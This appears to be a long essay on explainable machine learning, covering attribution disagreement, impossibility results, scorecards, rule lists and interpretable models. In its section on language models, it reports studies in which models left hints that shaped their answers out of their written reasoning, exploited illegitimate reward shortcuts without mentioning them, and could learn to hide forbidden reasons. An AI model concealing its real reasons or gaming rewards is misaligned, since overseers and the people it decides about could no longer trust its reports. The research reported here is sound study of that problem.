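Ribeiro and colleagues accepted in 2016 that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful to the model. They asked instead that it match the model's behaviour on cases similar to that of the person concerned.

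Rudin's conclusion depends on nobody being able to check the explanation. Her example is an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time and so is wrong for one person in ten. But a counterfactual makes a single claim about the model, and the bank can test it by running the altered application before sending the letter. The statement that the applicant would have got 0.40 with a typical income is exactly true, although it leaves out almost everything else about the model. It is also enough if she only wants one way to qualify, as long as the bank keeps using the same model. The EU's Court of Justice was open to explanations of this kind in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

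Rudin's stronger argument is that an explanation can predict a model's outputs almost perfectly and still describe the wrong calculation. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data she has seen. A model that included race could then reproduce the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them. She prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions". A defendant who believed the summary might prepare to contest the use of race when he should be checking his arrest record for errors.

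A partial account can be true and sufficient, but only for a particular purpose, and someone has to run the model to check that it is. The same comparisons on real models show how often this check is necessary.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy was a reason to refuse the loan according to one explanation, but a reason to grant it according to another.

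The researchers then compared six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on eight models and four datasets. They measured, among other things, whether two methods identified the same top facts, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each fact raised or lowered the model's output.

- **COMPAS data, seven facts per defendant.** For a neural network, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced rankings that ran in opposite directions.
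- **German loan applications, 20 facts each.** Disagreement was generally worse than on COMPAS. The researchers suggest that more facts leave more room for it.
- **News articles.** Most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.
- **Photographs.** LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches of the picture mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two other methods, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

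These figures do not show that most explanations are false, because the methods measure different things. Some measure the effect of a tiny change to one fact, while SHAP measures the effect of replacing it with a reference value. A model can respond differently to each, as the two-fact model did with income and debts. But a refused applicant who reads that her debts were "the main reason" isn't told which effect the lender measured, and she will probably take the phrase to mean that paying off her debts would help.

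The way people resolve these disagreements is at least as worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations of the same COMPAS prediction. When participants thought that a pair disagreed, they chose SHAP in two-thirds of the cases where it was one of the two. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how new it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. People who choose explanations by intuition will tend to discard those that reveal a surprising fault, such as the reliance on "Posting".

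In the study, 12 of 14 practitioners (86 percent) either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. With so few people, the exact percentage means little, and the interviews and model comparisons are better evidence.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a training method that lets developers adjust how much explanation methods disagree about a model. Reducing the disagreement could spare a bank the embarrassment of conflicting explanations, but it would help the applicant only if the explanations also became more accurate, since two methods can agree and both mislead her.

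### Why an attribution may not tell her what to change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attributions can be worthless as a guide to what a person should change. An attribution of −0.15 for income, for example, may not mean that earning more would help, though many people would read it that way. The result covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the person and the reference. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each fact's attribution depends only on its own effect.

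A model with one fact is enough to show the problem. Suppose the applicant earns $30,000, the reference applicant earns $50,000, and two models score them like this:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 (hers) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $35,000 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| $50,000 (reference) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Income is the only fact that can account for the gap, so it gets the full −0.10 under both models. A $5,000 raise would help her under model A and hurt her under model B, but she can't tell from the attribution which model she faces.

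Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is possible for any person, any fact and any attribution, as long as the family of models is flexible enough, which neural networks usually are. They imagine a user who has to decide from the attribution alone whether a model has some behaviour, such as an output that rises with income. They score how often she is right about models that have the behaviour and how often she is right about models that lack it, using the model in each group that she gets wrong most often. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on each, or 1 in total, and no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total.

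A bank's real model may be much better behaved than model B, the most awkward case, and most attribution methods are accurate for a model that just adds up its inputs. The researchers therefore also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them on credit approval, and took 20 examples from each dataset. They moved one fact up and down a little, recorded what the model did, and checked whether one could have predicted those results from the attributions.

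In almost all the experiments, SHAP was close to guessing at predicting whether raising an input's value would raise the output, and at detecting whether the input had much effect. LIME and other methods that look only at small changes sometimes did much better on tabular data like that in a loan file. On images, every method performed at about chance level. The experiments used neural networks, so they are weaker evidence about the bureau's trees, but they are still a strong reason to test any advice based on Shapley values before giving it.

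Bilodeau and colleagues recommend finding out what a model would do with different facts by simply running it with those facts. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90 percent reliability and no false alarms, whether a reasonably smooth model reacts to small changes in ten inputs. The loan applicant needs far fewer, since she probably wants to test only a few changes.

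Explanations can also fail when the facts a model uses are correlated. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together, and the bureau retrains its model every two weeks. One version relies mostly on income and the next, equally accurate, relies mostly on savings. An explanation that always ranks income first will be wrong about the second version, but one that follows each version will give the applicant a new main reason two weeks later, although nothing about her has changed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that under such conditions no ranking of facts can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

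*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions when a single group of inputs is correlated, and that attributing the output to groups of inputs avoids the problem. A bank could accordingly give "income and savings" as one reason for its decision. The applicant would get a more reliable explanation but would not learn which of the two to improve.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

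Developers who look for faults in their own model want the most revealing explanation they can get. A bank that has refused somebody may want one that she cannot use against it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, build their case on this difference. They argue as follows:

1. The law mostly requires explanations where the giver and the receiver have opposing interests.
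2. A complicated model has many plausible explanations for each decision, and no neutral standard picks out the true one.
3. So the giver can choose whichever explanation suits it, without anyone being able to prove that the choice was wrong.
4. An explanation chosen in this way cannot do what the law wants it to do.

Several experiments support step 2. On the German loan data, a common type of black box had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every applicant. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated for a typical applicant from a boosted-tree model also worked for a simpler model that had made the same decision. On a diabetes dataset, two models gave the same prediction for 94 percent of people, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when their predictions matched. A bank can therefore influence its explanations by choosing the method, its settings, the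 reference people and the model.

Explanations can also be made to hide a model's use of a protected trait, such as race or sex. Regulators who suspect discrimination should therefore test the model's decisions rather than rely on the accompanying explanations.

Whether step 4 holds depends on what the explanation is for. Bordt and colleagues are too pessimistic about using explanations to plan how to qualify. If all 100 counterfactuals are true, an applicant can use any one she receives, as long as the change is within her power. Bordt and colleagues are right about contesting a refusal, where her position is much worse because the bank can send her the counterfactual about her debts and leave out the one about her postcode.

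A law could remove some of these choices by requiring the bank to fix its method, settings and reference people in advance, use them for everyone and keep a record of them. It could also let the applicant ask what would have happened if she had owed $3,000 less, or if she had lived across the river. The bank would run both changes through the model and tell her the results. Answering ten such questions would take the bank very little work and reveal little of a model with 305 inputs, although a company could object if thousands of applicants pooled their answers. Even with these rules, the bank could still choose between two equally accurate models based on which one produces more convenient explanations.

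Medicine is less adversarial, at least to begin with. Bordt and colleagues describe a company that works closely with the doctors who use its software to detect skin cancer. The hospital and the supplier of the sepsis software also both want alerts that nurses can understand. After the man's death, their interests may conflict with the family's and with each other's. The supplier might prefer an explanation that emphasises a late blood result, while the hospital might prefer one that emphasises how little weight the model gave to his heart rate, so an investigator should choose the reference patient and run the comparison herself.

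### Asking a language model for its reasons

A bank that uses a language model can get an explanation by asking the model for one. Many of these models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks much more like a human explanation than a list of Shapley values does. An applicant might read that, given her income and three late payments, the risk was too high.

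In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether the reasoning a model writes out mentions what influenced its answer. By Anthropic's account, they gave a model a test question with a hint about the answer, sometimes a wrong one, and looked at cases in which the model had used the hint. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. The researchers also trained models on tasks that had an illegitimate way to get a high score. The models learned to use it and almost never mentioned it.

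Newer results are somewhat better, but not reassuring. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 percent of the time. It gives three likely reasons for the difference from the earlier 39 percent: its hints were more explicit, DeepSeek may have updated the model, and it counted more kinds of remark as an acknowledgement. Because the rate nearly doubled when the test changed, neither figure should be treated as exact. Even at the higher rate, R1's reasoning left out the hint in about a quarter of the cases where the hint influenced its answer.

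Which text the applicant receives also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced, taken from 12 openly available models.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning before the answer | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In both | about 32% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

About two-thirds of the time, someone who saw only the answers would have missed the hint. A bank that keeps the final recommendation but deletes the reasoning therefore loses much of the useful evidence.

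Tests that use hints may make written reasoning look worse than it is, because a model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out, and so has no need to write the step down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, compares the reasoning to a scratchpad that helps a model with long or complicated tasks. METR argues that such text can be very informative even if it leaves some steps out. This defence is stronger for a 40-step investigation of a company's accounts than for a decision on a small loan, where a model could act on a prejudice against a postcode as easily as on a hint, without a scratchpad.

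If the law required that a model's written reasoning never contain a forbidden reason, models could be trained to omit such reasons while still acting on them. Suppose a bank penalised its model during training whenever the written reasoning mentioned an applicant's neighbourhood. The model might stop relying on the neighbourhood, or it might only stop mentioning it. In the second case, the bank would still refuse the same applicants, but its records would no longer show that the neighbourhood was a reason.

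### Reading a model's internal activity

Another approach is to examine the numbers inside the model instead of the text it writes. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, and reports finding internal "thoughts" that do not appear in the model's output. If this worked reliably, an investigator could look for considerations that the written reasoning left out.

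Some researchers who study models' internal activity have become more modest about explaining whole models. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says his team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of complete understanding in favour of methods it can test on today's models. He draws on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, in which simply adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than complex methods.

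Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text are better suited to finding suspicious decisions than to justifying a particular one. If the text for a loan refusal mentioned the applicant's ethnicity, the bank would have good reason to investigate. But the bank could not conclude from text that left ethnicity out that it had played no part, because the text is itself a post-hoc explanation and can be unfaithful. The tools also need access to the model's internal numbers, which a bank that rents a model from its developer will usually not have.

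The bank can still change the application and run it again. In the earlier example, the model recommended refusing the applicant in 14 of 20 reruns. Suppose the bank halves the debts in her file and gets four refusals in another 20 runs. The bank can then tell her that lower debts would have made a refusal much less likely, without relying on the model's reasoning. Twenty runs of each version are enough to show a difference that large, but the bank would need hundreds to detect a small effect of her postcode.

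## How interpretable models work, and whether people understand them

A bank that scores applicants with a points card does not need LIME or Shapley values to find out why it refused one of them. People have designed such cards by hand for about a century. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) cites one from 1928 that predicted parole violations. Computers can now use past cases to find the best short card, and they can do the same for rule lists, small decision trees and models made of curves.

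### Points cards

Suppose the hospital had watched for sepsis with this invented card instead of its software. The last column shows the points the man who died would have had at 02:15.

| Line on the card | Points if true | His points |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature above 38.5 °C | 1 | 1 |
| Heart rate above 110 | 1 | 1 |
| More than 22 breaths a minute | 1 | 1 |
| Low blood pressure | 2 | 0 |
| High lactate in the latest blood test | 2 | 0 |
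| **Total** | **7** | **3** |

The formula risk = 1/(1 + e^(4 − points)), where e is about 2.718, turns the point total into the probability of sepsis. Three points give 1/(1 + e), or 27 percent. Four points give 1/(1 + 1), or 50 percent. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

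His risk of 27 percent is below the alert level of 29, and his family could see that one more point would have triggered the alert. They could also see that, if his blood test was late, a high lactate result would have taken him to 73 percent. The card also shows that an alert level of 29 works the same as one of 49, because no total gives a risk in between. In effect, the hospital was choosing between alerting at three points and at four.

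A real card called 2HELPS2B predicts seizures in intensive-care patients. It has six lines, and its curve is one point lower, so that two points mean 27 percent and three mean 50 percent. Ustun and Rudin's program RiskSLIM built it from 5,427 recordings of brain activity with 87 possible inputs. RiskSLIM looks for the card that minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of lines)

Here n is the number of recordings, and sᵢ is patient i's total plus a constant, which is −4 on the sepsis card. The label yᵢ is +1 if the patient had a seizure and −1 if not. The first term grows when the card gives a low risk to patients who had seizures or a high risk to those who did not. The second term adds C₀ for every line on the card. The points must be whole numbers within a small range, such as −5 to 5.

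An easier method is to fit a model with decimal weights and round them, but any weight smaller than 0.5 becomes zero. When Ustun and Rudin tried this on data from a bank's telephone marketing campaign, rounding removed every line from the card, which then gave every customer the same 12 percent chance of opening an account.

RiskSLIM searches the whole-number cards directly. It replaces the curved loss function with straight-line pieces that never rise above it, which gives a lower limit on the loss of all the cards in one part of the search. If that limit is higher than the loss of the best card found so far, RiskSLIM discards that part. Once no remaining part can contain a better card, it has proved that its card is the best one. With at most five lines per card, it completed the proof within 20 minutes for two of six test datasets. For a dataset of spam emails, it could not rule out a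 card with a loss up to 28 percent lower than that of the best card it found.

Developers can also add conditions, for example that a previous seizure must never lower the predicted risk. The neurologists wanted an easier version of 2HELPS2B, because some of its lines could require a doctor to check many patterns in a recording. Ustun and Rudin limited the new card to four inputs. It ranked a patient who later had a seizure above one who didn't about 80 percent of the time, down from about 82 percent, so the neurologists could judge whether the convenience was worth the loss.

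### Rule lists and small trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that fits a person decides the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, applied their program CORELS to 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores. It found this list, which predicts about as well as COMPAS whether someone will face a new charge within two years:

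1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict none.

(Published versions of the list differ slightly in the age bands.)

Eric Loomis could not find out how COMPAS used his sex, but one line of this list shows how it uses sex, so a defendant's lawyer would know what to object to. Sex affects the prediction only for defendants under 21, when the list predicts a new charge for a man with a clean record but not for a woman with the same record.

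The list does not use race, which CORELS left out even when Angelino and colleagues included it as an input. Yet the list wrongly flags Black defendants more often than white ones, as COMPAS does. Angelino and colleagues point out that Black defendants in these data were younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Reading the four rules cannot reveal the unequal errors, so even a fully readable model needs outcome tests.

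CORELS minimises the share of people it misclassifies plus a penalty λ for each rule. Angelino and colleagues set λ at 0.005, so a rule is worth adding only if it prevents errors for at least half a percent of people, or about 31 of the 6,217 used for training. The program chose from about 122 possible conditions, which can form roughly 211 million ordered lists of four rules, and far more that are longer. It can skip most of them because later rules never change a case that an earlier rule has decided. If the errors of the first two rules, plus their penalties, already exceed the total for the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards every list that begins with those two rules.

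"Optimal" here means the best rule list for a particular set of data, and slightly different data can produce a different list. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the people each time. Seven runs produced the list above or one much like it. The other three added a rule that predicts a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would therefore get opposite predictions depending on which other people were in the data.

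Decision trees are more flexible than rule lists because the next question depends on the last answer. Older programs choose the most helpful question at each step and never revise that choice. Rudin says the resulting trees may use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. Newer programs search for the best small tree, much as CORELS searches for lists. In *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), one such program, GOSDT, reached 90.9 percent accuracy on tic-tac-toe data with a tree of 16 end points. Two other programs reached 82.4 and 86.9 percent with trees of the same size, and one of those trees contained repeated questions.

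These searches can be slow, so much of the later work tries to speed them up. *Branches* (2024) calculates an upper limit on how well any completion of a partial tree could perform. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) first trains a more complicated model and uses it to guess where the good small trees are. With these guesses, GOSDT was generally faster than a commercial program whose method is secret. An applicant can follow a finished tree without knowing how the program found it, so the secrecy matters less than it may seem.

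### One curve for each input

A card or a rule needs a threshold, so a heart rate of 111 may count while 110 does not. An additive model draws a smooth or stepped curve for each input instead:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of inputs

Here β₀ is a constant and f₁ might be the curve for age. To find a patient's risk, someone reads one value off each curve and adds them up. Explainable boosting machines are a widely used version. The program starts with flat curves and fits a very small decision tree that uses only one input to the remaining errors. It adds a little of that tree to the input's curve, then moves to the next input, cycling through them all many times. Afterwards it looks for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error and shows each pair's effect as a coloured map. In the earlier two-fact lending model, a pair term could show separately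 the extra harm from combining low income with high debts, which SHAP split between the two.

### Why asthma appeared to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks were the most accurate models. But another program, which learned readable rules, found that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die than other patients.

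Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to treat at home would have denied these patients the care that kept them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They could have corrected this, for example by leaving asthma out of the data, but they decided against using the networks on patients because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a weighted sum, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but could be fixed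 by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the study's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model has 56 graphs, 46 for single facts about the patient and ten for pairs of facts. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. A doctor can delete or redraw such a graph.

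An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same intensive care. Caruana notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) that the model is rewarded for such patterns. He considers it a good model for a health insurer, which needs to know how many patients will die under normal care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

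Deleting the asthma graph only partly repairs the model. Asthma no longer lowers the score, but the deletion does not show how many asthma patients would die at home, because few of those in the data went without intensive care. Doctors have to supply that knowledge. Wheezing is also among the 46 facts, and its graph may still contain part of the pattern.

Readers can also misunderstand a graph if they do not know how a hospital keeps its records. The heart-rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 because the data contain no patients with a recorded rate in that range, but a reader could take it to mean that the rate makes no difference there. In the dataset, 91 percent of patients have a heart rate of zero, which means that their rate was normal or that nobody measured it.

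### What counts as interpretable

Rudin, Chen and colleagues argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that the constraints that make a model interpretable depend on the field. A loan model that uses five facts is easier to follow than one that uses 300, but a model that recognised birds from five pixels would make no sense to anyone. For data in tables, they generally prefer a model whose full calculation people can understand to one that is only partly understandable.

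The computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguishes between working through a model's whole calculation in a reasonable time and understanding each of its parts. A person can do both with the sepsis card. Each part of the pneumonia model is a graph that a doctor can understand, but few people could keep all 56 in mind.

These standards can conflict. A decision tree with 200 end points may need only eight questions to reach a decision, so a loan applicant can easily check her own path. But a regulator who wants to know whether any path disadvantages immigrants has to examine all 200. Rudin describes a similar model that consists of hundreds of grounds for refusing a loan, such as a recent late payment combined with a high share of late payments. Any one ground that applies to an applicant is a true and sufficient reason for refusing her, so the bank can explain its decision by showing her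 just one. But if two grounds apply and she fixes only the one the bank named, it will refuse her again, so it should list every ground that applies.

Each part of a weighted sum of 3,000 inputs is simple, but nobody can grasp the whole. The bank could show an applicant the ten largest contributions to her score, but if the other 2,990 inputs each took away 0.01 points, together they would lower her score by almost 30 points. Caruana and colleagues nevertheless call an additive model intelligible even though it uses thousands of inputs to predict whether patients will return to hospital. Rudin sets a stricter standard for data in tables, noting that people can handle only about seven things at once. An expert with several weeks to study such a model could probably find a strange weight in it, as the pneumonia researchers did in theirs, but an applicant who has only a letter from the bank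 could not.

A short rule is most misleading when it depends on an opaque score. A bank's rule "Refuse anyone whose credit bureau score is below 0.45" has one input and one step, and is easy to apply. But if the score comes from 500 decision trees, the applicant learns almost nothing from the rule. A definition of interpretability based on the number of inputs or steps would still classify it as interpretable. A useful definition has to require that each input can be traced back to something the applicant can recognise and check, such as a missed payment.

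### Networks that explain what they see

Pixels mean nothing on their own, so none of these models suits photographs or X-rays. Rudin describes a neural network that identifies birds by comparing them with examples. During training, it selects small patches of the training photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it finds the part most similar to each prototype, multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. A birdwatcher can look at the matching patches. The network uses these similarities to reach its answer, so the patches are not a post-hoc explanation.

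The network does not show why it scores two patches as similar. It compares numbers that many ordinary neural network layers compute from each patch. The birdwatcher can see that the network matched two heads, but not whether the match came from a stripe, the colour or the blurred leaves behind them. Patches that look alike to her may also get very different numbers.

Prototypes can still reveal gross errors. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that was using the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and was not direct evidence of disease. If the word had appeared in a prototype, a radiologist would probably have noticed it.

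Another approach connects parts of a network to named concepts. In concept whitening, which Rudin helped to develop, developers supply example pictures of each concept, such as beds and aeroplanes. The method then adjusts one layer of the network so that each concept has its own axis, and pictures of beds score high on the bed axis.

An axis can measure something other than the concept it is named after. In one of Rudin's examples, a picture scores high on the bed axis in the first layer because it has warm colours. Early layers respond to colour and texture, and the axes correspond to the meaning of the concept only in deeper layers. Even there, people can see how high a picture scores on the bed axis but not how the network computed that score from the pixels. A hospital that used an axis called "fluid in the lungs" would have to test whether the axis measured fluid or just the brightness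 of the image.

### Experiments with readers

Most of these judgements about what people can understand come from the people who build the models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that the judgements should be based on how users behave. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people in the United States, recruited online.

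Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. In the first three experiments, some saw a model with two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area), and others saw one with eight. Some could see how many dollars the model added for each bathroom or square foot, while others saw a black box. For ordinary apartments, the model gave everyone the same predictions, so any difference in their estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

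People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black-box model followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the participants.

The researchers also tested whether people would notice a serious error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

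| People | What was different | Correction of the error by people who saw the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | Actual New York prices | Smaller than with a black box |
| 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Smaller |
| 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 800 | Some people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Smaller without the warning, no clear difference with it |

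Seeing the weights never clearly helped people correct the error, and in three of the four experiments it made them worse at correcting it, unless they got a warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights also made the least accurate estimates for ordinary apartments.

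The participants were not experts, had little at stake, and worked with only one kind of model. A nurse who used the same five-line card every day might learn its weaknesses, or she might stop reading it. The results are still good evidence against assuming that people will catch a model's mistakes just because they can see how it works.

Readable models can still help experts find faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the weights that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule in much the same way. In both cases, experts had time to examine the model itself, whereas the participants were trying to price an apartment.

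A hospital that adopts a sepsis scorecard should therefore have doctors examine it line by line before anyone uses it on patients. During a night shift, a message that a blood result is missing would probably help a nurse more than the full list of points.

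## Whether interpretable models predict as well as black boxes

A hospital that replaces its sepsis software with a scorecard can check every line of the scorecard, but patients will be worse off if it misses more cases. Researchers disagree about how often a hospital or a bank has to choose between interpretability and accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that the two *necessarily* conflict. The US defence research agency DARPA once illustrated the usual view with a chart on which better-performing models were harder to explain, but Rudin points out that the chart used no data and had no units on its axes.

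She claims that there is often no significant difference in how well readable models and black boxes predict when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as age or missed payments, and analysts have prepared them well. A single dataset with a large gap would not refute this, because she does not claim that a readable model always predicts as well as a black box.

The answer also depends on how one measures performance. If five in 100 patients develop sepsis, software that never raises an alert is right 95 percent of the time. Instead of comparing overall accuracy, a hospital should set both models to catch the same share of cases and count the false alarms. A bank mostly needs a model to rank applicants correctly, and two models that make the same number of errors at one cut-off may rank people quite differently.

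How well an interpretable model predicts also depends on the effort put into building it. Rudin thinks it unfair to compare a decision-tree program from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are worse. She expects analysts to study the first results, correct the data and try again, but a benchmark on a fixed dataset leaves out that process. She accepts, however, that many organisations have nobody trained to build interpretable models. A small lender could therefore lose accuracy by using one, even where Rudin's team would not.

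### Many nearly equal models

Rudin explains why accurate readable models might be common with an idea named after *Rashomon*, a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title for datasets that many different models fit about equally well. Her argument goes like this:

1. For many datasets, a very large number of different models are nearly as accurate as the best one.
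2. A large and varied collection of models probably includes an interpretable one.
3. So for many datasets, some interpretable model is probably nearly as accurate as the best one.

The Rashomon set is the collection in step 1. Formally,

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

F contains all the models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f on the past cases, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error someone is willing to accept. If the best model is wrong about 20 percent of past borrowers and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong about at most 21 percent. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) uses the same idea to define a conflict between accuracy and interpretability, which occurs when none of the accurate models is interpretable. The loss is the accuracy given up by using the most accurate interpretable model instead.

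*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) tries to justify the "probably" in step 2. One of its theorems treats the simple models as a random sample of all models. If one model in 100 is good, the probability that a random sample of 500 contains at least one good model is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99 percent.

They call this setup artificial because nobody picks simple models at random. Five-line points cards have a lot in common, since each uses only five facts. If repayment depends on 50 facts, every possible card may predict poorly.

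Their measurements also show that chance alone cannot make a good card likely. They estimated the share of good models among decision trees with seven levels of questions, and even the *large* shares were around 10⁻³⁹ or 10⁻⁴⁰. With 87 possible inputs and points from −5 to 5, there are fewer than four trillion five-line cards, far too few for a random draw to succeed. (The tiny shares are less damning than they look. A full tree of this size has 128 end points, and one with random answers has only about a 3 in 10³⁹ chance of getting all of them right. The shares are more useful for comparing datasets.)

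Another theorem relies on two conditions instead of chance. Each good complicated model must have a simple model that gives similar outputs, and similar outputs must lead to similar errors. The Rashomon set must then contain simple models, and a larger set contains more of them. But anyone who doubts that a points card can replace 500 decision trees will doubt the first condition.

The experiments are more persuasive. Semenova and colleagues ran five standard methods, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on 38 datasets. On the datasets where the share of good models was largest, the methods performed within about five percentage points of each other. This suggests an easy check: run several different methods and, if they do about equally well, look for a simple model. The check is a sensible guide to where to look, but a bank would want to know about gaps much smaller than five points.

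### Why unpredictable outcomes favour simpler models

Data about people may have large Rashomon sets because so much of what happens to people is unpredictable. Whether a loan applicant repays depends partly on whether she loses her job next year, which her file cannot show. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, call this unpredictable part noise and argue as follows:

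1. Noise makes a model's error vary more from one sample of people to another.
2. A model fitted to one sample therefore does worse on new people, especially if it is complicated enough to fit the accidents of that sample.
3. Analysts notice this when they test on cases they held back, and they switch to a simpler kind of model.
4. Among simpler kinds, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best, so an even simpler one may do.

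They tested this by flipping some recorded outcomes at random. As they flipped more, the best depth for a decision tree fell. In 12 datasets with up to a quarter of the outcomes flipped, the number of nearly optimal trees rose on average. For step 4, they checked 19 datasets and found that the share of good models shrank as the kind of model became more complex. They acknowledge that their evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

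This is a good reason to expect little benefit from a very complicated model when the outcome is noisy. It doesn't show that a points card is complex enough. In the same experiments, noise also reduced the best number of trees in a boosted model, but a credit bureau that cut its model from 500 trees to 200 would still have a black box. The amount of data matters too, because the penalty in step 2 shrinks as the number of past cases grows. A bureau with ten million files can use a level of complexity that would ruin the predictions of a clinic with 2,000 patients.

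### What a restriction does to the error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability. They assume only that someone can say of each model whether it is allowed, without looking at the data used for training. Requiring interpretability then means choosing from a smaller set of models, and the error of the chosen model has two parts:

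error = lowest error possible in the set + extra error from choosing with limited data

A smaller set of models can never reduce the first part, and may increase it by excluding the best model. It can reduce the second part, because there are fewer ways to be misled by accidents in the data. Which effect is larger depends on the amount of data, as these invented figures show.

| | All models | Interpretable models only |
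|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible error | 18.0% | 19.0% |
| Extra error with 2,000 past cases | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| **Total with 2,000 cases** | **21.0%** | **20.0%** |
| Extra error with 2 million past cases | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| **Total with 2 million cases** | **18.1%** | **19.0%** |

The clinic gains a percentage point by requiring an interpretable model, and the bureau loses almost as much. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that interpretability can reduce accuracy, improve it or make no difference, so researchers who report opposite results may all be right about their own data.

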